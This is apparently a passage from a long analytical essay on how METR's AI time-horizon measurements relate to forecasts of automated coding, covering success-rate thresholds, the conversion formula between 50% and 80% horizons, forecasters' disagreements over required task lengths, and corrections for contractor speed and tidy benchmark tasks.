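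Cheaper tokens would not have helped the agents much, because experiments on rented chips made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks a less wasteful setup could make the experiments considerably cheaper. But the agents had mostly stopped finding improvements well before the money ran out, so METR doubts that lower costs would have taken them much further. They were short of ideas, and running 3,000 copies of such an agent would not make it a superhuman coder.

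The comparison somewhat disadvantages AI. The $2,500 covers only human labour, while the agents' cost includes their experiments. Contestants had also spent two years making the easier improvements, and the agents worked without human help.

If an agent takes on a task three times as long and the run costs three times as much, it is exactly as cheap relative to a human as before, so larger bills for longer runs do not by themselves mean that AI is becoming less competitive. In the early 2025 data, the median run cost about a thirtieth of the human price, so costs could have risen a long way before humans became cheaper. The ratio can be very different on a problem that experts have already worked hard on, as the speedrun shows.

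The Decoder points out that METR's test also left out the newer models Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. GPT-6 Astra came out even later. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 matches its predecessor's performance with 26% fewer steps on average. If each step takes as long as before, Opus 5 is about 1.35 times as fast, which is useful but only a small part of a 30-fold speedup.

METR expects that agents will eventually be better value than people at any budget, at which point the expenditure horizon will no longer exist. If this were true of all frontier AI research, many definitions would count that research as automated. An AI company would have little reason to pay a human engineer for work that an agent could do better at any budget, whether or not the agent was 30 times as fast.

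## Choosing the success rate

A coding agent has to get the work right, however cheap and fast it is. An AI with a one-year horizon may finish half of its year-long projects or nearly all of them, depending on the success rate used to define the horizon. Only an AI that finishes nearly all of them sounds like a replacement for a company's engineers, so a one-year threshold means little unless the forecaster also specifies a success rate.

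### Converting one rate into another

The conversion from a 50% horizon to an 80% horizon is one case of a general formula, which METR (2026) gives in an analysis of its own modelling assumptions:

$$h_p=h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon, $\beta$ is the slope of the curve and $p$ is the success rate. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If the factor is five, $4^{1/\beta}$ must equal 5, which makes the slope about 0.86. An AI with a 50% horizon of one work year would then have the following horizons.

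| Success rate | Odds of success | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 2,000 hours (one work year) |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 400 hours (ten work weeks) |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 156 hours (just under four work weeks) |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 66 hours (about eight working days) |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 10 hours (a long working day) |

So an AI that finishes half of its year-long projects would reach 99% only on jobs of about a day. If the slope stayed the same and horizons kept doubling every 131 days, the pace METR measured for models since 2023, the AI's successors would need about ten months to reach 80% on year-long projects and almost three years to reach 99%.

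The 99% figure extrapolates the curve far beyond the data and is very sensitive to the slope. If the 50% horizon is four times the 80% horizon, the 99% horizon in the table would be 20 hours, and if it is six times, the 99% horizon would be 5 hours. The gap can be even wider. In March 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours and its 80% horizon at a little over one hour, a roughly tenfold gap that would cut the 99% horizon in the table to about one hour.

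The curve also predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. The fitting procedure heavily penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong, so a few such failures flatten the whole curve. METR illustrated this by changing Opus 4.6's record so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 80% horizon almost doubled, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better. Other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

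For the same reason, an 80% horizon cannot independently confirm the 50% one. Both come from a curve with only two adjustable numbers. Kwa points out in a note for METR that better results on very hard tasks, those a model completes about a fifth of the time, can lower the model's 80% horizon. When METR tested different curves on tasks not used in the fitting, the version that gave every model the same slope predicted results best. In that version, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so it adds no information about a particular model.

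### Why AI 2027 used 80%

An obvious standard for an AI that replaces a company's engineers is the engineers' own success rate, which is probably below 50% on METR's scale. Lifland and Jurkovic count an AI as successful only if it finishes a task at least as quickly and cheaply as a human, and the human time comes only from successful attempts.

Suppose ten equally good engineers try a task. Two give up, and the other eight take ten hours on average, with four finishing sooner and four later. METR would call this a ten-hour task, but only four of the ten engineers finished within ten hours. An AI exactly as good as these engineers would score 40%.

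The distribution of people's times may lower the score a little further. If it is lognormal, with a long tail of slow attempts, half of the successful attempts are faster than the geometric mean, but with a shorter tail, fewer than half are.

Lifland and Jurkovic nevertheless set the requirement at 80%, mainly because AI skills are more uneven than human ones. They guessed that an early-2025 AI with a 40% success rate at human speed and cost would reach only 45% to 50% if it could take ten times as long. A good engineer with ten times as long would presumably finish most of the tasks. Many of the AI's failures would therefore be on tasks it cannot do at all, and a company without engineers would have nobody else to do them. For an AI like that, they thought the requirement might have to be over 90%. They chose 80% instead because they expected a superhuman coder to be much better at planning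 and correcting its own mistakes, and because they wanted a rate for which METR publishes data.

AI skills were still very uneven in late 2026. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports figures from *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's study of how it uses coding agents internally. Without help, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. A company could safely hand over much of its training-run monitoring to these agents, but it would still need its inference engineers.

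Lifland allowed for the same unevenness on the eight-hour RE-Bench problems. An AI whose average score equals the best human's would probably have to beat that human on more than half of the problems, because bad results can lower the average more than good ones can raise it. He guessed a 60% success rate at eight hours and converted this into an 80% horizon of roughly two and a half hours. The formula gives almost the same answer if the 50% horizon is five times the 80% horizon.

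The forecast treats the 80% success rate as certain, although it describes the figure as highly uncertain. Its argument is that any adjustment to the rate could be made to the task length instead. On the curve in the table, requiring 80% success on one-year tasks is equivalent to requiring 50% success on five-year tasks. This substitution works if an AI's failures depend mostly on task length. It works less well if the AI lacks a particular skill, because its average success rate could keep rising while it still failed every task that needs that skill.

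### The baseliners' own horizon

METR also calculated a horizon for its baseliners, using the same method as for AI. The horizon was about an hour and a half, even though the baseliners could spend up to eight hours on a task.

Kwa and colleagues think this figure is artificially low. People were paid bonuses for success, so someone stuck on a hard task could often earn more by guessing or by giving up and moving on to an easier one. Others lacked the right expertise or stopped for unclear reasons, perhaps boredom. Of roughly 460 attempts at HCAST tasks, 286 succeeded, and the success rate on the longer tasks was often below half.

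Jurkovic took the figure more seriously. If skilled professionals have a 90-minute horizon, an AI with the same horizon might already outperform people at many coding tasks. Jurkovic therefore thought an AI with a one-month horizon could probably automate large parts of AI research and development with a little input from human colleagues, and so chose a much shorter required length than Lifland did.

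Later models give some reason to doubt the first step. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes in 2025, longer than the baseliners', and Opus 4.6's was about 12 hours in March 2026, but neither model could replace a company's engineers. Those engineers know their own code, can ask a colleague and don't usually abandon a project because another one pays better, so the baseliners' failures are a poor guide to how often they fail.

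The figure shows that a 50% success rate is a demanding standard on METR's longest tasks, which many of the professionals who tried them failed to complete. At those lengths, a fixed rate of 50% or 80% does not correspond to any known human level. Comparing AI with people at each task length would avoid this problem, but only if METR's baseliners had a good reason to keep trying.

### What rate real work needs

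An agent can save time with a surprisingly low success rate if someone can check its work quickly. When METR tried agents on problems from one of its own code repositories, the maintainers who looked after the code took 3.5 minutes on average to review an attempt. Suppose a maintainer reviews the agent's work and does the job over again if it is wrong. For a job that takes the maintainer 20 minutes, the agent saves time on average if it succeeds more than 3.5 times in 20, or about 18% of the time. For a five-minute job, the figure is 70%. (This ignores the time needed to write the instructions and the errors that the maintainer misses.)

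An agent that succeeds on 18% of jobs leaves the maintainer to do the other 82%. To replace the maintainer, the agent would need a much higher success rate or a way to find and fix its own failures.

Retries can help if a test catches every failure. If attempts were independent, an agent with a 50% chance on each would succeed within four attempts 94% of the time, but real attempts are not independent. On tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 failed about a third however often it tried, and was inconsistent on another third. If it completed the inconsistent tasks half the time, four attempts would raise its success rate from 50% to only 65%, and further attempts could not raise it above 67%.

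Tests also let some bad programs through. Suppose a test passes every correct program and one in ten of the wrong ones, and the agent keeps trying until something passes. If half its programs are correct, 91% of those that pass will be correct. If only a tenth are correct, the figure drops to 53%. Retrying is therefore most useful on tasks the agent already gets right fairly often.

Speeding up a script is easy to check, because the agent can run the old and new versions and compare their outputs and running times. Cleaning the data for a large training run is much harder to check. A mistake might remove useful documents without an error message, and the company might notice only weeks later, when the new model turned out slightly worse than expected. If the mistake costs 50 times as much as the labour the agent saves, and nobody can catch it in time, handing over the task saves money only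 if the agent succeeds more than 98% of the time. Kwa also gives 98% or more as the required rate for tasks where reliability is critical and the result is hard to verify.

Very few tasks in METR's suite penalize a single mistake, partly because such tasks would make human baselines more expensive. Kwa and colleagues also found that agents without clear feedback often could not tell whether their solution was right. Two of the hardest tasks for their length required agents to guess a hidden function and use information about it sparingly. A single required success rate therefore suits some coding work better than the rest. Forecasters can instead separate tasks by how easy they are to check, as the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt does.

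Success may also decline more gradually with task length in real work than on METR's tasks, which would make the choice of success rate matter more. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares an estimated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale with one of about 12 minutes, 133 times shorter, from OpenAI's internal data. OpenAI's agents completed almost half of their two-to-four-hour tasks. If the 12-minute horizon and this completion rate describe similar agents, the 50% horizon on this work is roughly ten times the 80% horizon, about double the ratio that Kwa and colleagues found.

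Some of that gap could come from tasks that nobody could have completed, as Naam's critics suggested. Researchers try things that turn out not to work. If 15% of requests to an agent were impossible, it would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Neither the agent nor the best engineer could reach 90%.

A steady rise in reliability may not reduce human work proportionally. Kwa points out that an AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure will take longer to fix. An engineer who used to fix ten obvious bugs a day might spend the day looking for a single obscure bug.

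### Why 99% horizons are out of reach

If important parts of the work need a 98% or 99% success rate, it would be natural to measure horizons at those rates. But Kwa estimates that a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. With 300 tasks, an AI that succeeds 99% of the time would fail about three, and one that succeeds 95% of the time would fail about 15, so the two would be easy to tell apart. With 30 tasks, even the 95% system would have about a one in five chance of a perfect score.

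METR's enlarged suite has only 228 tasks across all lengths, far too few for this. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the method, counted only 14 tasks of one to four hours in the original suite, although the best models of 2025 had horizons in that range. The tasks would also have to be varied enough to include the problems an AI fails at in practice, because three hundred versions of the same debugging problem would mostly measure skill at that one kind of debugging.

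Faulty tasks also make a 99% horizon hard to measure. If 2% of the tasks are broken or unfair, even a perfect AI scores 98%, and its measured 99% horizon is zero. The share of faulty tasks must therefore be far below 1%. Having 2% faulty tasks hardly affects a 50% horizon, where half of the attempts fail anyway.

Measuring a 99% horizon for present models would also require very short tasks, which METR says are harder to design and to time reliably. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, GPT-5's 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes implies a 99% horizon of about 40 seconds. Testing an AI that might replace a company's engineers would require much longer tasks. If each task took a work month, timing one person on each of 300 tasks would take about 50,000 hours, or 25 work years, which is about 20 times all the human time that went into METR's 2025 paper.

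METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at nearly the same pace. This is a reasonable guess, but their similar growth is weak evidence for it, since both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve. Kwa recommends a more flexible curve for measuring higher success rates when the benchmark is large enough.

### The rate an automated coder needs

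The AI Futures Project still states its requirement for an automated coder as an 80% horizon, but its forecasters disagree about how reliable the AI has to be. Lifland's median requirement was 125 years, while Kokotajlo's was one year. In the comments on the project's blog, Lifland said he thought they differed mainly because Kokotajlo considers a lower success rate sufficient and expects the tasks an automated coder must do to be shorter.

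Both forecasters give an 80% horizon, so if they disagree about the success rate required, their horizons will differ in length. On the curve in the table, someone who thinks 50% is enough will name an 80% horizon one-fifth as long as the horizon named by someone who agrees about the tasks but requires 80%. For this disagreement alone to explain the 125-fold difference, one forecaster would have to accept 50% while the other required about 98.5%. Unless they are that far apart on reliability, much of the difference must come from how long they think the tasks are.

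## Choosing the task length for real laboratory work

Forecasters who agree on an 80% success rate can still disagree about how long the tasks must be, and their published answers differ by a factor of about a thousand. In *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Lifland said that people "disagree wildly" about how capable an AI must be to replace a company's coders. He called this one of the two biggest limitations of forecasting with horizons.

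Every figure in the table is an 80% horizon in working time.

| Forecaster | Date | Milestone | Central estimate | 80% interval | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic | April 2025 | SC | 1.5 months | 16 hours to 2 years | METR's suite |
| Lifland | April 2025 | SC | 6 months | 1 week to 12 years | Real work, timed against the best engineers |
| Lifland | April 2025 | SC | 10 years | 1 month to 1,200 years | METR's suite, extended to longer tasks |
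| Greenblatt | 2025 | A stage before full automation of AI research | 1 month | – | METR's suite |
| Kokotajlo | December 2025 | AC | 3 years | – | METR's suite, extended |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | AC | 1 year | – | METR's suite, extended |
| Lifland | December 2025, unchanged in April 2026 | AC | 125 years | – | METR's suite, extended |

Jurkovic's month and a half is about 250 working hours, and Lifland's 125 years is 250,000. The forecasters are also very unsure of their own figures. The top of Lifland's interval for real work is 600 times the bottom, and he would have liked to give very long requirements even more weight. He thought an AI that could do six-month tasks fairly consistently should be able to automate large coding projects, and that a task length under a week was very unlikely to be enough.

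Only the six-month figure refers directly to real work. The others are horizons on METR's benchmark or an imagined extension of it. A forecaster may require a longer horizon there because the tasks are tidier than real ones and the human baseliners are slower than a company's best engineers. In 2025, Lifland's benchmark figure was 20 times his real-work figure. At that ratio, his 125 years would correspond to about six years of real work, and Kokotajlo's one year to about two and a half weeks, though Kokotajlo may not accept the ratio.

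Lifland raised his benchmark figure from 10 years to 125, although an AC has to do the same coding tasks as an SC. Kokotajlo lowered his in April 2026 because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. METR had estimated that model's 80% horizon at a little over an hour, so he presumably found it more useful than he would have expected from its horizon.

Ryan Greenblatt's one-month horizon is not a requirement for full automation. A reader who asked Greenblatt about it in 2026 assumed that full automation would come some time after AI reached that horizon.

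Nobody could have checked any of these thresholds when the forecasters chose them. METR has warned that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, the low end of Jurkovic's interval.

### Splitting a large project

Engineers usually divide a year-long project into pieces that take days or weeks, so an AI that can do the pieces might seem able to do the whole project. In the forecast by Lifland and Jurkovic, Jurkovic's claim about a one-month horizon was more modest, since it assumed a small amount of input from human colleagues.

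Suppose a project would take one engineer 40 weeks and divides neatly into 20 two-week pieces. An AI that succeeds on 80% of two-week tasks would get about 16 right. If its failures were independent, its chance of getting all 20 right would be only about 1%. An engineer who could quickly find the four bad pieces and redo them would spend eight weeks on the project instead of 40. If nobody could tell which pieces were bad, the system wouldn't work and the company wouldn't know why.

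Somebody also has to divide the project. That might take only three days, but whoever does it must foresee how the pieces will fit together nine months later. When engineers split up a long task, much of its difficulty shifts to dividing the work, checking the pieces and joining them.

Whether an AC has to do these things itself depends on who is left at the company. The definition removes the coding staff but keeps the research scientists and managers. If those who remain can divide up projects and check the results, a horizon of weeks might be enough. But at many companies senior engineers do this work, and if it counts as coding, the AC has to do it too.

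Lifland and Jurkovic's more detailed model from 2025 treats some of this work separately. It starts with an AI that can do fairly tidy projects that have clear instructions and ready-made tests and change at most 10,000 lines of code. For these projects they required an 80% horizon between 8 hours and 6 months, with a midpoint of a little over two weeks. They guessed that by the time the AI could also handle huge codebases, vague goals and several interacting projects, its horizon would have grown to about six months.

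The forecasters expected handling interacting projects to be a small step. Lifland estimated that it would take 1.4 months of AI progress at the 2024 rate, Jurkovic 1.2 months, and the FutureSearch forecasters two months. Lifland reasoned that an AI capable of very long tasks in large codebases would already have most of the skills needed. That is a fair reason to use task length as a proxy for the ability to run a big project, but it also suggests that an AI good only at two-week pieces may not have that ability.

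### Staying ahead of the work

Kokotajlo also favors a short requirement because he expects the AI to improve while it works. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, Lifland describes this as reaching "escape velocity". On this argument, an AC's horizon only has to be long enough that, from then on, the AC improves faster than its tasks get longer. Lifland adds that he doesn't feel he fully understands the argument.

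Suppose an AI starts a huge project with a horizon of one work year and works five times as fast as one engineer. The company keeps replacing it with newer models, so the horizon doubles every four months, which is Kokotajlo's median estimate of the current doubling time. After six months, the AI has done 2.5 years' worth of human work, and its horizon is 2.8 years. After a year, it has done five years' worth, and its horizon is eight years. The horizon always exceeds the amount of work done, but only narrowly in the sixth month.

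More generally, if the AI works $s$ times as fast as one engineer and its horizon doubles every $d$ years, the horizon stays ahead as long as it starts above

$$H_0=\frac{s\,d}{e\ln 2}\approx0.53\,s\,d$$

where $H_0$ is in work years. For the AI in the example this is 0.88 years, so Kokotajlo's one-year requirement would be just enough. An AI that worked 30 times as fast would need to start at 5.3 years, because it would reach the long tasks sooner. With a horizon of only one year, it would fall behind almost at once and not catch up for about two years.

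The required horizon also depends on how fast horizons grow. If they doubled once a year instead of every four months, the AI in the example would have to start with a horizon of 2.7 years. A forecaster who uses this argument therefore can't choose the threshold first and then extend the trend to see when AI reaches it.

Giving an AI credit for its successors is also a problem because, in the AI Futures Project's model, an AC has to match the coding staff of a present-day company using the skills it has now. The argument for giving that credit fits the layoff test better. Managers who expected a much better model in four months might well keep the AI and let the engineers go, even if the current model could not finish everything they had planned.

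### Faults that show late

The main worry about a short horizon is that some mistakes don't show up in short tasks. An engineer who designs the system that saves the state of a training run may assume that all the chips are in one building. The design works for ten months. Then the company starts training across two sites and finds that hundreds of files depend on that assumption.

A two-week task ends long before anyone could notice this. An AI that regularly made such choices could succeed on 80% or even 99% of two-week tasks while slowly making the company's code unworkable. On a two-year task it would have to deal with the consequences of its early decisions, so a two-year horizon is much better evidence that it makes such decisions well.

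However, bad design matters less if the code can be rewritten quickly. A system as fast as an SC could redo ten months of one engineer's work in a little over two days, while an AI working at human speed would need another ten months. But rewriting the code would not recover the computing power the company had already used on runs with the flawed design, and those runs can cost far more than the engineering.

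Another argument for a long requirement is that experienced staff have tacit knowledge, which they never write down. A reader commenting on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the post introducing the AI Futures Project's current model, defended the model's very long horizons because they thought an inflated horizon was a reasonable way to allow for such knowledge.

For example, an engineer who has spent three years at a company may recognise a strange pattern in a training run as the effect of a faulty batch of chips and fix the problem in an hour. Measured by that engineer's time, it is a one-hour task, but this leaves out the three years in which the engineer learned what to look for. A brilliant newcomer might take weeks, and so might an AI with a one-month horizon.

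An AI that could do three-year tasks would presumably learn such things along the way. But a longer horizon is a crude proxy for this ability. An AI might do very well on enormous self-contained problems and still remember nothing about last month's training runs. The engineers might get more use from one with a modest horizon that knew everything in the company's message archive.

The FutureSearch forecasters had a similar concern. They expected AI to need memory to balance the wishes of dozens of people at the company, whose goals are unclear and keep changing. This was one reason they thought learning to work without tests or a clear specification would take 18.3 months of AI progress. Lifland estimated six months and Jurkovic three. Lifland thought an AI that had mastered long tasks should find vague ones fairly easy, but he admitted that progress on easily checked tasks had repeatedly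 led him to expect more real-world impact than he then saw.

### Fifty engineers for two years

Lifland says he and Kokotajlo also disagree about how to count the time for tasks that many people do in parallel. The counting method can change the threshold more than any argument about what the AI can do.

Suppose 50 engineers spend two years building a new training system. No one works on it for longer than that, so it could count as a two-year task, or 4,000 hours. But together the engineers put in 100 years of work, or 200,000 hours, which is 50 times as long for the same project and the same AI.

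Some reasonable answers fall in between. An engineer who did the whole project alone would waste no time on meetings or on waiting for other people's code. The forecasters assume that doubling speed is worth quadrupling headcount, so 50 engineers achieve as much as one who works $\sqrt{50}$, or about seven, times as fast. One engineer at normal speed would therefore need about seven times as long as the team, or about 14 years.

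If Lifland added up everyone's hours, Kokotajlo counted the time from start to finish, and both had projects like this in mind, the counting rule would account for a factor of 50 in the 125-fold gap between them. Everything else, including reliability, would account for the remaining factor of 2.5. Lifland doesn't say which rule either of them uses, so the counting rule could account for much less of the gap.

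METR has not had to choose how to measure team projects, because one person can do each of its tasks. METR (2026) describes a horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace, which seems to rule out adding up the hours of people who worked at the same time. Lifland told AXRP that he prefers to pick one suitable expert, assume they will eventually finish, and count how long they take. Taken literally, this means a single engineer would build the entire training system, which would take 14 years or more.

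The better rule for an AC depends on how well AI agents work together. A company would run many copies, and if they coordinated as well as engineers do, no copy would have to handle more than one engineer's share of the project. The longest share would probably be the lead engineer's, which lasts two years. If the copies kept breaking each other's code, one agent might have to keep track of the whole project, and the longer counts would be more accurate. METR's benchmark doesn't help much here because all its tasks are self-contained, as Kwa has pointed out, while most human projects that last months involve other people.

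So 100 years seems too high for a project like this. An AI would need a 100-year horizon to replace 50 engineers only if it were much worse at teamwork than they are, or had some other weakness that the longer horizon compensated for.

### Is a horizon of years overkill?

Kwa criticised the two forecasters' task-length requirements in comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. Kokotajlo's requirement was still three years at the time, and the other forecaster's was 125 years. Kwa thought both were far longer than an AI would need to automate so much coding that experiments and research taste became the bottleneck.

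Kokotajlo agreed about the 125 years and said this was a big part of why he had chosen a lower figure, though he wanted to think about it more. Brendan Halstead, who also works on the model, thought a requirement of that size might be reasonable. He referred Kwa to Lifland's written explanation and suggested they discuss it in person.

Kwa's objection is convincing if the question is when coding will stop holding back AI research. Lifland told AXRP that, as he remembered it, the model predicts a roughly 15-fold speed-up from unlimited coding labour if research taste and computing power for experiments stay the same. More coding labour therefore adds very little after a certain point, so a company could get most of the benefit while its engineers still did a few of the longest and hardest tasks.

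But that company would not have an AC, because it would still need the engineers, so the objection uses a lower standard than the one the forecasters chose. Kwa later extended his own estimate of how automation rises with the horizon and found that AI would do nearly all coding at a horizon of about 14 years. (This matches the answer for the 50 engineers only by coincidence.) Fourteen years is about a ninth of Lifland's requirement, but almost five times the three years that Kwa had considered overkill for the lower standard.

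### How much help from a manager

Kwa also objected that a horizon of several years has no clear meaning, because an engineer on a three-year project gets guidance along the way. If the engineer talks to a manager for an hour a week, the project includes about 150 hours of guidance, and the engineer never works for much more than a week without it. It is unclear whether an AI with a three-year horizon would be able to do the project with the same amount of guidance or with less. METR's tasks can't settle this, since none of them involves a continuing exchange with a person.

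The answer could greatly change the horizon required. An AI that tends to go off course after two weeks might finish the three-year project if someone corrected it every week, but it would almost certainly fail if it heard from nobody until the end. Jurkovic's 150 hours of human guidance, 2.5% of the 6,000 hours of work, could therefore determine whether the AI needs a horizon of weeks or years.

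This makes a short requirement more plausible for an AC than for an SC. A company that replaced 100 engineers with 100 agents of about the same speed could give each agent an hour of guidance per week of work, because its managers already do this for the engineers. With an SC, the same company would have 3,000 copies, each finishing a 40-hour work week in 80 minutes. Giving each copy an hour of guidance per work week would require 2,250 people on duty at all times. Even an hour per work year would require 45.

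The copies would therefore have to do years of work between conversations with a human, or other AIs would have to manage them. The published figures don't reflect this difference. Jurkovic's figure of a month and a half, the shortest required task length for replacing a company's coders, is for a superhuman coder (SC).

The AI Futures Project had tried to make long horizons more definite by imagining an extended version of METR's suite. Kwa knew this but still found it unclear what a three-year horizon meant. Halstead replied that the model uses the horizon only to estimate the effective compute needed for an AC. (Effective compute is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms.) Halstead added that other methods could also estimate this, and that the team would have liked to include some.

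This is a sensible defence of the model's structure, but it leaves Kwa's question open, because someone still has to decide what the horizon means if the estimate is based on one. Kwa later wrote in a February 2026 research note for METR that he suspected horizons are too poorly defined to determine how much their growth will accelerate.

### When to hire a human instead

In a footnote to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Kokotajlo interprets an AI's horizon as the task length at which an employer should switch from the AI to a person. If an AI has a one-year horizon, an employer is better off using it for coding tasks much shorter than a year and hiring a human for tasks much longer than a year. This interpretation works for a horizon of any length and doesn't require timing anyone.

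This partly answers the question about feedback. The employer can imagine giving the AI and the human the same manager, and count any extra time the AI needs from the manager as a cost of using it. The success rate also becomes less important, because the AI only has to be a better choice than the available human, who may fail too.

On this reading, an AI that is better than people at coding tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, since an employer would never have a reason to switch to people. Ordinary exponential growth can't produce such an AI, because a one-hour horizon stays finite however often it doubles, and the employer should still hire people for anything much longer. Kokotajlo expects AI to outperform people at every length eventually, so he thinks the horizon must reach infinity, either through doublings that come faster and faster or in a sudden jump. He argues that anyone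 who insists on an exponential trend needs a different interpretation of the horizon.

METR's definition depends instead on how often the AI succeeds, regardless of whether it does better than a person. Lifland and Jurkovic pointed out in 2025 that under this definition the horizon might never become infinite. If the success rate keeps falling as tasks get longer, it will eventually drop below 80%, even for an AI that beats every human. They noted that METR's human baseliners also succeeded less often on longer tasks.

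Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, gave Lifland a more extreme example, in which only one person in 10,000 can do a set of tasks, but that person takes an hour on each. METR's method would count them as one-hour tasks, because it uses only the times of people who succeed. An AI that completed 30% of them would be far better at them than almost anyone, and an employer would choose it over an ordinary engineer, yet its 50% horizon on such tasks would be less than an hour.

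Lifland agreed that the definition has odd consequences. He still expects horizons to become infinite on any sensible version, because AI should eventually be better than people at planning, noticing mistakes and changing its approach. These skills matter most in long tasks, so the AI's advantage over people should grow with task length. On METR's charts, the curve of success against task length would flatten until it stayed above 80% at every length. Lifland acknowledged that this did not seem to have started yet.

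Lifland has a related intuition that an AI must learn many different skills to go from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks, but hardly any new ones to go from 100-year tasks to 500-year tasks. An AI that can keep a project on course for a century would already know how to plan and correct itself. He has found it hard to state this argument rigorously. If it is right, his 125-year requirement is less extreme than it looks, and choosing it over Kokotajlo's one year changes the forecast date much less than a ratio of 125 would suggest.

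An AC has to match the output of the whole coding staff, but it doesn't have to be better than people at every task length. It could be slow and wasteful on the longest tasks and make up for this on the rest, as long as it could finish all the company's essential work. Its horizon on Kokotajlo's reading could therefore be finite, and the company would still benefit from having a few engineers for the longest projects. Only an AI that left human engineers with no advantage at any length would need an infinite horizon.

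A one-year requirement is therefore consistent with Kokotajlo's reading, but that doesn't show that one year is the right number. In December 2025, Kokotajlo described the requirement as "kinda up in the air", since it depends on the interpretation. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project said it was unclear what horizon corresponds to an AC, or whether any finite horizon does.

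## Converting the real-work requirement into a benchmark score

Lifland's two 2025 requirements for a superhuman coder, six months on real work and ten years on METR's suite, describe the same AI. The six-month figure is based on how long the work would take the best engineers with a strong incentive to finish. The ten-year figure is what METR would report if it had much longer tasks of the kind it already uses and still based its times on paid contractors. Lifland needed the ten-year figure because he was extending a trend in METR's measurements.

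Suppose a company's best engineer can do a job in one hour and a contractor needs five. METR would list it as a five-hour task, so an AI that can just about do it gets a five-hour horizon, even though the job takes the engineer one hour. A threshold set in the engineer's hours therefore has to be five times as long on METR's scale to require the same ability. Tidy tasks also lengthen the measured horizon. If an AI can do ten-hour tasks that come with clear instructions but only one-hour tasks that don't, METR's suite will make its horizon look ten times too long.

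Lifland and Jurkovic list several such corrections without putting a number on each. Together, the corrections account for the factor of 20 between Lifland's central estimates. They also widen his 80% interval, which runs from one week to 12 years without them and from one month to 1,200 years with them. Lifland admitted that 1,200 years sounds high but still found it plausible, because METR's tasks might be very different from real ones, or its contractors much slower than the best engineers.

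The two intervals also imply how unsure he was about the correction itself. On a logarithmic scale, the real-work interval spans 2.78 powers of ten and the benchmark interval 4.16. If his doubts about the correction were independent of his doubts about real work, the correction's own interval would span

$$\sqrt{4.16^2-2.78^2}\approx3.09$$

powers of ten, or a factor of about 35 on either side of 20. The right correction could then be as high as 700 or as low as 0.6. A correction below 1 would mean that METR's tasks are harder than the company's.

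### Contractors and newcomers

METR's baseliners are skilled, but Lifland points out that they aren't the best engineers available and don't always specialise in the subject of the task. Kwa agreed in a note for METR in January 2026 that engineers at leading AI companies would be faster, but neither says by how much. RE-Bench scores give a rough idea of how much skilled people differ. On a scale where the reference solution scores 1, the median eight-hour attempt scored 0.66, and the best tenth scored above about 1.22. But those scores don't show how much sooner a top engineer would have finished.

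METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which offsets a little of this. An ordinary average would give task lengths about 25% longer, and allowing for the failed attempts would increase them further.

Familiarity with the code is easier to measure. METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours for a new hire or a freelancer, not for someone who knows the project. Kwa and colleagues tested the difference by giving real jobs from one of METR's code repositories to both its maintainers and outside contractors.

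| Job | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a plotting step that crashed | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 76 min |
| Change the weighting in a statistical procedure | 20 min | 113 min, and the result still needed changes | 5.5 | 93 min |
| One part of a larger issue, in a slightly different version | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 64 min |
| Write simple comments in ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 18.6 | 88 min |

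The ratios differ by more than a factor of three, but the extra time is similar in every row. A newcomer seems to spend a little over an hour learning how this repository works, whatever the job. Four jobs are weak evidence, but they suggest that the correction shrinks quickly as jobs get longer. An extra 80 minutes makes a five-minute job 17 times as long but an eight-hour job only 1.2 times as long.

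Kwa and colleagues found the same pattern in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues from open-source projects. Annotators estimated how long each issue would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR's contractors tried four of the issues estimated at under 15 minutes and averaged 33 minutes, about eight times the 4 minutes METR had assumed. On two issues estimated at one to four hours, they averaged 132 minutes, compared with the assumed 120.

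A large company's code takes much longer to learn than METR's repository. New employees can take from a few weeks to more than a year to settle in. If learning the code takes a month, a newcomer finishes a six-month project in seven months, and the correction is about 1.2. If it takes a year, the correction is 3. Lifland also expected familiarity to matter less on long tasks, so multiplying a threshold of months or years by the full 5 to 18 would overcorrect.

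Like the contractors, AI agents are new to the repository. They succeeded on METR's jobs about as often as the contractors' times would predict, and much less often than the maintainers' times would. In 30 attempts, no agent managed to write the comments that took a maintainer five minutes. The contractors often didn't know the repository's tools, whereas the agents knew the tools but struggled to keep track of a real codebase.

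### Tidy tasks and passing tests

Lifland guessed that the most important difference between METR's suite and real work is feedback. Automatic scoring requires someone to decide in advance exactly what counts as success. Kwa adds that AI companies can use any automatically scored task for training. Models therefore get a lot of practice on such tasks, and a benchmark would need more realistic tasks than the companies' own training tasks to avoid overstating the models' ability.

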